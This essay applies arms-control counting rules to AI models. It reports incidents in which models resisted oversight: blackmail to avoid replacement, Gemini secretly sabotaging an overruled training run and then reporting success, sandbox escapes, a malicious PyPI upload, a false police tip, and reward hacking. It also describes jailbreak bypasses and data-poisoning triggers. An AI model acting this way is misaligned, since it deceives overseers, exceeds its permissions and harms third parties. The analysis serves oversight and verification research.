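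People without inspection rights had been attributing warheads by missile type all along. New START's published data gave only totals for Russia, so when the Congressional Research Service projected the Russian force in 2019, it had to assume a number of warheads for each type of missile. It assumed four for the new RS-24, but noted Russian press reports of "no fewer than 4" and calculated that six or seven on each could bring Russia up to the treaty limit. Since 2023, American officials have had to make similar estimates, though with better intelligence.

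Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's executive director, has proposed that the nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Governments could use satellites to check much of the freeze by counting silos, submarines and aircraft. To check the warhead promise, they would have to let inspectors back in or agree again to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile and bomber.

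## Grok and Claude models under different instructions and safeguards

Some AI companies already sell the same model in products that behave differently. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers its Grok models through an account on the social network X, a separate app and a service for businesses. Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with different safeguards. Three episodes involving these products show how much it matters whether a behavior is attributed to a deployment, a version or a whole model family.

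Suppose that a treaty had prohibited the behavior in each episode, and that the developer had to take whatever the rule covered offline until it fixed the problem. These products would have gone offline:

| Episode | If the deployment answers | If the version answers | If the family answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X posts antisemitic material, July 2025 | The X account | Every product that runs the same Grok 3 weights | Grok 4 and all other Grok models too |
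| Grok turns photographs of real people into sexualized images on X, January 2026 | Grok's image tools on X | The Grok app and website too, if they run the same image model | Grok's text models too |
| Mythos 5 shows that it can break into software, June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 too | Every other Claude model too |

### The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts

On the evening of July 6, 2025, xAI added several lines to the instructions it publishes for Grok. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, one line told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. Another, which Fortune (2025) also quoted, told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

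xAI changed something else the next night. Around 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it updated the code that feeds the X account, and the update brought back a set of discarded instructions. On July 8 the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. xAI disabled it after the update had been live for 16 hours.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. The company ran experiments, including some in which it removed parts of the instructions, and blamed three of the reintroduced lines. In these lines, Grok was told that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to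 go along with the extremist views it found in a thread.

*xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'* also quotes the company as saying that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is correct in the sense that xAI did not blame any change to the weights. But if removing a line stops a behavior, the line was necessary for it, and the model may have been too. Another company's model, given the same three lines, might still have declined to praise Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed.

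Accounts also differ on which instructions were responsible. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* blames the July 6 line permitting political incorrectness, not the three that xAI identified. xAI removed that permission from Grok 3 after the posts, but according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, it gave a similar one to Grok 4, released on July 9. This suggests that the company did not regard the permission as the cause.

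### Whether other Grok products would have done the same

In the nearest thing to a test, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, the connection that software developers use, with the instructions xAI had used on X at different dates. Restoring earlier instructions reproduced Grok's earlier answers. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May instructions, but under the July 6 instructions it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

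The Times measured political slant, not antisemitism, so its result supports a limited conclusion. Instructions written for the X account changed Grok's answers in a similar way when somebody supplied them elsewhere, and products without those instructions did not show the effect. Even with the instructions, Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination leaned left.

xAI would have a strong case for making only the deployment answer. It had found the lines and removed them, and a business customer who never used them had no reason to expect the behavior. Taking the business service offline would have hurt that customer without preventing any more posts. Under a family rule, xAI would also have lost Grok 4 at its release because of instructions given to an older model.

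A skeptical treaty partner would reply that three sentences of instructions were enough to produce the behavior. API customers can write their own instructions, so a single edit might have produced the same behavior in any deployment of Grok 3, and outsiders would not have seen the edit. xAI's published instructions offered little reassurance, because the lines it later blamed were different from those it had just announced. A developer can also restore deleted instructions much faster than a country can put warheads back on a missile.

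The partner's reply works less well if the parties have to apply it to everyone. People can probably get most models to write something hateful with suitable instructions, so a red line on that capability would cover most of the industry. A red line on the tendency to write hateful things would be more useful, and the evidence from July 2025 is about the tendency of one deployment. The deployment rule fits that evidence, as long as the other parties can find out which instructions were in use.

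Within days, Grok 4 repeated the name "MechaHitler", though for a different reason. As Willison (2025) recounts from xAI's explanation, the model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the viral story about its predecessor. xAI responded by changing the instructions again. Any model with web access could have found the same story, although its repetition by the next version of Grok would have seemed to vindicate a family rule.

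### Sexualized images on X and in the Grok app

Around the start of 2026, people used a new Grok feature on a mass scale to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". X then imposed limits in two steps. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) and TechSpot (2026) described what each step left open:

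| Date | New limit | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Grok's account made and edited images in its replies only for paying subscribers | Editing on X's desktop site and in X's app, and the separate Grok app, which was free |
| January 14 | Grok's account stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users. X also blocked new images of this kind in places where they were illegal, including the United Kingdom | The separate Grok app and website |

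The second set of limits did not work immediately, even on X. Matthews (2026) reported that staff at The Verge could still make such edits a day later and that X's announcement left out the separate Grok site. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, said of that site, "We can generate nudity in ways that Grok on X cannot." In early February, Reuters reported that Grok was still producing sexualized images of real people in response to private requests, even when the person asking warned that the subject had not consented (summarized in Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*).

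xAI could argue that the X account deserved separate treatment because of how it published the images. It posted them in public replies, often where the person in the photograph and thousands of strangers would see them, while the app delivered them to one user. That is a real difference in harm. But a user could make an image in the app and post it on X by hand, so limits on the account alone mainly added a step.

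A treaty partner would therefore have a better argument for the version rule here than after the antisemitic posts, which depended on unusual instructions that other deployments did not have. The images required only an image tool and a weak safeguard, and Bouchaud's tests showed that the Grok site had both. A deployment rule would have left that site running until somebody caught it separately.

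Several governments acted against more than the X account. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all access to Grok in January. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI, as The Express Tribune's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026) reported. Turkey had already banned the chatbot in July 2025 for insulting its president, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

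A government can easily block a service nationwide because it can see the service's name and web address. It cannot see which weights produce a given answer, much as a satellite could photograph a silo but not the warheads inside. But the name is a crude guide to behavior, because "Grok" covers both text models and an image generator. People who used Grok to write code lost access because of pictures that a different tool had made.

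### One set of weights sold as Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on testing both, describes them as "two configurations" of one new model with the same weights. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and Anthropic lifted some of these for Mythos 5.

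Even these two names did not cover every combination of safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it would also give some biologists Fable 5 without its biology safeguards but with its hacking safeguards.

The hacking safeguard works in two stages. A small detector monitors signals inside the network during every conversation. If it flags something suspicious, a separate AI model uses the detector's result to help decide whether to block the exchange. When an exchange is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the API get a refusal by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. At launch, Anthropic estimated that its new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

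Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, in other words as Mythos 5:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average number of steps completed, out of 16, toward taking control of the engine that runs web code in Chrome | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a fully working attack from known crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| CyberGym: known software flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

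The difference is tenfold on the Firefox test and small on CyberGym, so the choice of test would matter a lot to a treaty that set a threshold. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tests when its safeguards blocked flagged requests outright, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. The system card gives no hacking scores for Fable 5. The model's safeguards had flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, which would take over the flagged work. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to react in that test, where runs lasted up to 300 turns, and a skeptic would want to check how far the model had got by then.

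### Whether one should answer for the other

Anthropic carried over some test results from Mythos 5 to Fable 5, but not hacking scores. It tested for deception and cooperation with misuse mainly on Mythos 5, and said that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same.

Anthropic also applied a result from Fable 5 to Mythos 5. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and told each model that it would be shut down unless it made the most money. Fable 5 was the only one to start fixing prices with its competitors. Anthropic treated this as a test of Mythos 5 because Fable 5's safeguards never sent a request to Opus 4.8 during the test.

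These choices are consistent. No safeguard acted on price-fixing, so there was no reason to expect Mythos 5 to behave differently under the same instructions. A safeguard did act on hacking, so its reliability matters there. Whether to attribute one product's behavior to the other therefore depends on the behavior, and a single rule for all behaviors would get some of them wrong.

Anthropic would object to a version rule for hacking because the rule would take Fable 5 away from everyone to stop hacking that its safeguards already blocked. Most sessions never trigger the safeguards, and a Fable 5 customer cannot turn them off. Anthropic could also cite its testing, in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards and did not find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks.

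The treaty partner would worry less about ordinary customers than about Anthropic, its government and thieves. Anthropic can lift the safeguards at will, and had done so for its Glasswing partners. A spy who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards. Anthropic thought that a capable and determined state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short first round of tests.

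Inspectors also need to know when a safeguard is affecting their results. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its usefulness for AI research. Researchers complained of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic replaced the limit with a visible switch to an Opus model. An inspector who tested Fable 5 during its first day or so could have mistaken the limit for a weakness of the model.

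The two sides' arguments concern different dangers, so neither refutes the other. If the red line is meant to stop members of the public from getting help with hacking, Fable 5 should be able to be exempted from the presumption, as a visibly different bomber could be under START I, and Anthropic should have to prove that the safeguard works. If the red line is meant to stop a state or a company from possessing the capability at all, the safeguards are irrelevant and the presumption should still apply to Fable 5.

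### The American order of June 2026

The United States government soon treated the two products together. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" or giving any foreigner access to them, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were unaffected.

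In effect this was a version rule. Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5 because of a fault in Fable 5's safeguards, although the bypass revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, whose hacking safeguards had already been lifted. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, described the two as "a single AI model". Lawyers were unsure what kind of thing the order covered. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the department had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

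Anthropic argued that the evidence did not set this version apart from others. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, a red line on writing that attack would have caught most of the industry without a rule extending it to other versions or families.

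On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government could name the users of Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. If the decision had depended only on what each product would do, Fable 5 should have returned first, since it had more safeguards. A deployment includes its users, who may matter more than the software for a capability like hacking.

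The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report them and work with the government on future releases, and that Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but this did not change the model's weights. A version rule would therefore have to specify whether the same weights can return to service behind a better safeguard or the developer has to train the behavior out of them.

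The successors Anthropic released in September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again shared one set of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's public chat site, where it received extra safety instructions, than without them. An inspector who tested only the chat site would overestimate how well the same weights handle harmful requests for a customer who writes different instructions.

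The September release also made the deployments harder to list. Anthropic limited direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations, but it also used the model to run Claude Security, which scans customers' code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it. A treaty that named Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the two deployments of these weights would have omitted Claude Security.

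## Whether behavior carries over between versions, copies and tests

A type rule assumes that items of one type are alike, and two SS-19 missiles from the same factory were similar enough for a treaty. AI models are less uniform. Grok and Fable 5 showed how much instructions and safeguards can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Retraining does change the weights, and hosting companies may run altered copies.

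### Two versions of GPT-4o in one week

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

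OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter users. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery.

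The two versions of GPT-4o had the same name and most of the same training, but the later one's behavior was a poor guide to the earlier one's. A rule covering the whole family would also have banned the earlier version, which OpenAI brought back to fix the problem. A rule covering individual versions would have fit this case better, but its drafters would have needed more than a name to identify each version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year.

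OpenAI did not publish flattery rates for the two versions, so the episode can't show how much a tendency typically changes from one version to the next.

### Eight Claude models on the same tasks

Better measurements came from a series of accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Each had to find a secret piece of data on a target machine, a task known as "capture the flag". The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

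Anthropic then built simulations of similar situations and ran eight released models through them. In one, a model could find the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the model's surroundings and tried to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package or breaking into a third party's system. The other tasks were ordinary programming jobs that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

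| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Every model did something severely harmful in at least some runs. If a red line prohibited any occurrence, the parties could have tested one Claude model and correctly concluded that the other seven crossed the line too. But if the line were set at a 50 percent rate, only Mythos 5 would have crossed it in the flag task. Mythos 5 and two other models would have crossed it in the sandbox tasks, and those two did not have the next-highest rates of harmful acts in the flag task.

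A model's rates were also hard to predict from those of its immediate predecessor. Mythos 5.1 committed harmful acts less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. Opus 4.8 committed harmful acts more often than Opus 4.7 but tried to escape less often.

Anthropic warned against using these numbers to rank its models precisely, because the results depend on how the auditor works. It also thought the rates were probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Those cautions matter less for a gap as large as that between 82 and 33 percent.

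In another experiment, the company replayed the real incidents up to a decisive moment and let different models take the next step. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent of the time and Opus 5 every time. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85 percent of the time. These replays covered only one step, and each model was continuing work that another had begun. Still, Opus 5 was among the most cautious models in one situation and among the least cautious in another, so an inspector who saw only one of these results would have misjudged it.

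The models also did similar things for different reasons. Mythos 5 kept asserting in its written reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate at which Opus 4.7 engaged with the target barely changed, from 69 percent to 67. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A remedy that worked for Opus 4.7 might therefore do little for Mythos 5, even if a treaty put both under the same prohibition.

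A tendency can change a lot within a single training run. Anthropic scored its models from 1 to 10 on "biased reasoning", which includes explaining away evidence that a target is real, where 1 is best. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to about 1.7 by the end. Across released versions, the average rose from about 2.4 for Mythos Preview to about 4 for its successor, Mythos 5, then fell to about 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

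### From blackmail in 2025 to sabotage in 2026

The best-known comparison across developers is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers placed 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Some models learned from company email that they would be replaced and tried to blackmail an executive to prevent it. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail or other insider misconduct in up to 96 percent of tested scenarios, and that other developers' models behaved similarly. On that evidence, a rule covering only the Claude family would have been too narrow.

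It would also have gone out of date. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that it completely removed the behavior from newer models. Anthropic traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on surviving. A developer can train against a published scenario, so success on the original tests is weaker evidence about unpublished ones.

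Some of the same researchers looked for new ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional AI laboratory where an AI agent runs the experiments. The agent has objected to a training run that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled it. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly overwrote with zeros a file the run depended on, then reported that everything had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader asked directly.

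The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and separated secret sabotage from interference that the model disclosed:

| Developer | Model | Secret sabotage | Disclosed interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |
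| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |

The Claude models ranged from 2 to 13 interventions in 20 runs. Every model from the other developers except Gemini 3.1 Pro fell inside that range, so knowing that a model was a Claude was almost no help in predicting how often it would interfere. Chance is unlikely to explain the spread, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for Opus 4.7 (roughly 3 to 30 percent) and Opus 4.6 (43 to 82 percent) do not overlap. Secret sabotage did not extend to Gemini 3.5 Flash either, although with no cases in 20 runs its true rate could still be as high as 16 percent.

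Lynch and colleagues consider 20 runs enough to show that a behavior recurs in a model but too few to rank models by how often they show it. They also refined the scenario mainly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low count for another model may only mean that nobody had found the variation that would trigger the behavior.

### What a derivative inherits

Further training can change a derivative model's behavior far more than the trainer intends. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models further on code with security flaws. The models then gave disturbing answers to unrelated, open-ended questions about power, harm and society. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of this work that such a model may still refuse a directly harmful request, so an inspector who checks only refusals could miss the change.

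Later studies produced the effect by training models from the downloadable Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, and even the smallest possible add-on was enough to produce the effect.

The original model still has some influence on behavior after narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from such training was broad but uneven across questions. Measurements taken inside the model before the training could partly predict which answers would go wrong.

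These experiments used training data chosen to cause bad behavior, but similar behavior can arise by accident. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper from Anthropic about a model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to *reward hack*, or collect the reward for a task without doing it properly. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

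Anthropic returned to reward hacking in its September 2026 assessment, using a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The exploits were so easy that the test measured a model's willingness rather than its skill. None of the eight released models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. A type rule that applied a parent model's result to its derivatives would have missed the variant's behavior, while one that applied a derivative's result to its parent would have attributed to Opus 4.8 an attack it never made.

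A derivative can also pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in small versions of Qwen and Gemma. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper ties the effect to LoRA. If so, a developer who retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA might not see it.

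Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same initial weights for hidden traits to pass between them. Of the Kestrel models, the outside firm's derivative of the published weights meets that condition. Kestrel 2 Mini is a different network, so it should not absorb hidden traits this way, even though it shares the Kestrel name. For hidden traits, then, descent from a common base model is a better boundary than the product name. But any student, including the rival's model, can learn traits that are visible in the answers by imitating them.

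*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a behavior passed from one model to another only after the training data was mixed with ordinary data. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, to speak only German, and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then trained a new student on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. It answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt mentioned another name or no name.

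Longer training did not explain the result, since training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the mixture still produced no German, and using twenty times as many such lists produced at most 4 percent. The researchers suggest that because every list from the German-speaking teacher was both a number puzzle and a message from Michael, training on those lists alone tends to attach the trait to number puzzles, so it never shows up in conversation. Adding ordinary puzzles from other users rules out that association and leaves Michael's name as the trigger.

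The researchers got similar results without a teacher model. They trained Qwen3-8B on archaic American bird names from a nineteenth-century book, labeled with Michael's name, and the model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8 percent of its answers to Michael. When they added current bird names under other users' names, the figure rose to 72 percent. The effect on harmful behavior was smaller. Training on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that asked for it, left the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction at about the original 7 percent. Mixing in clean examples raised that rate to 16 percent, with no increase under an ordinary instruction.

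Clarke and colleagues planted these triggers deliberately, in models much smaller than the leading ones, but their results show how two inspection shortcuts could fail. An inspector who checked each training dataset separately would have cleared both the German teacher's lists and the ordinary ones. An inspector who tested only the finished derivative would have cleared it too, unless they happened to write as Michael.

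### Copies that may have been altered

Under New START, inspectors could identify a missile by its serial number. A customer who sends a request to an AI service usually has to trust the service about which model answers. The host may have *quantized* the model, rounding its weights to save memory and money, or substituted a cheaper one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical way to check whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. An auditor gives both the same prompts and collects their answers. The test then estimates how likely the difference between the two sets of answers would be if both came from the same model. To compare tests, the researchers gathered a million answers from five models, including quantized versions, watermarked versions and copies run by commercial hosts.

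A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), applied the method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It tested eight combinations of service and model, across three services, on mathematics, science and safety questions. At one service, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's differed statistically from the official ones on both the mathematics and the science questions. A separate method, which identifies models by their characteristic answers, also indicated a mismatch.

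The threshold in these tests was 5 percent, so about one in twenty tests of a genuine copy would wrongly flag it. Eight combinations and four sets of questions make 32 tests, which would produce one or two false alarms even if every copy were genuine. A repeated mismatch, like the one at the first service, is therefore much better evidence than a single one. A match proves less than a mismatch because it applies only to the questions the auditor asked, as *Real Money, Fake Models* cautions.

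Suppose an inspector catches Kestrel 2 copying its weights on a reseller's service. The parties would need to know that the May version was running before attributing the behavior to it. A statistical difference between the reseller's model and the May version would give the developer a reasonable defense, but not a complete one, because a quantized copy is still a derivative and might have inherited the behavior.

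### Whether a test predicts what happens in use

Some AI models recognize tests and behave differently in them, whereas a missile flies the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being evaluated, and that suspecting an evaluation had a "moderate effect" on its conduct, generally making it more compliant. Anthropic did not think this had kept the company from learning about important problems in the model.

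In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5. No other model did so in more than 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced the suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model can recognize a test without writing it down, so the models may have suspected one more often than these counts show.

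Mythos 5's suspicion that its environment was fake seems to have made its behavior worse. In 76 percent of the simulated runs where it did something severely harmful, it reasoned as if the whole environment were fake. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Because the environment was a simulation, Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior would carry over to the real world. A test may therefore understate one model's bad behavior and overstate another's, and an inspector can't correct for both with the same adjustment.

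The company's ordinary tests had also been misleading. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged the model's behavior roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models, but noted that it sometimes acted recklessly. In the flag task three months later, Mythos 5 committed severely harmful acts about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no solution within bounds, so the release tests had missed this situation, much as GPT-4o's had missed flattery.

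The UK AI Security Institute saw the same version misbehave on the real internet. The institute had turned off the hacking safeguards and deliberately allowed web access, which was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The version and task were the same in every run, yet about four in five runs stayed within scope. If the runs were independent, an inspector who tried only three would have had about an even chance of seeing no violation.

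Test results are an even weaker guide to how often a behavior will occur in general use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Those four involved seven runs. A behavior that appears in most runs of a scenario built to provoke it can thus be extremely rare overall, because few tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. The parties to a red line would have to decide whether to apply it to the rate in such scenarios or to the overall rate.

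On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder and more varied incidents in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Some of the sites were run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found did little real-world harm and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

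ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on the Philadelphia police's site for unsolved murders to submit a false tip about seeing someone near the scene. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and informed the department on October 7.

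Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic suspended live web access for all its internal evaluations, including those of models with no known incident. This precaution makes sense because losing web access during tests is a much smaller loss for a developer than losing the model, but it doesn't imply that every Claude model would have sent the police a false tip.

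### What shared descent predicts

Hacking ability passed from one version to the next much more reliably than the willingness to misuse it. By Anthropic's measurements, Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests. Over the same three versions, the average score for biased reasoning got worse and then much better. The rate of severely harmful acts fell from 82 percent for Mythos 5 to 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was far better at hacking than Opus 5, yet the two committed harmful acts at almost the same rate.

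The difference may arise because customers pay for skill, so developers try to preserve it when they retrain a model, but try to remove bad tendencies as soon as they find them. If one version can break into a browser, it is reasonable to presume that later versions built from it can too, unless the developer shows otherwise. The inference is weaker for earlier versions, which may not have acquired the skill yet, and for smaller models sold under the same name. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test shows that the Claude name alone predicts little about hacking ability. All these figures come from one developer, and the pattern might not hold if a company deliberately trained a skill out of a model.

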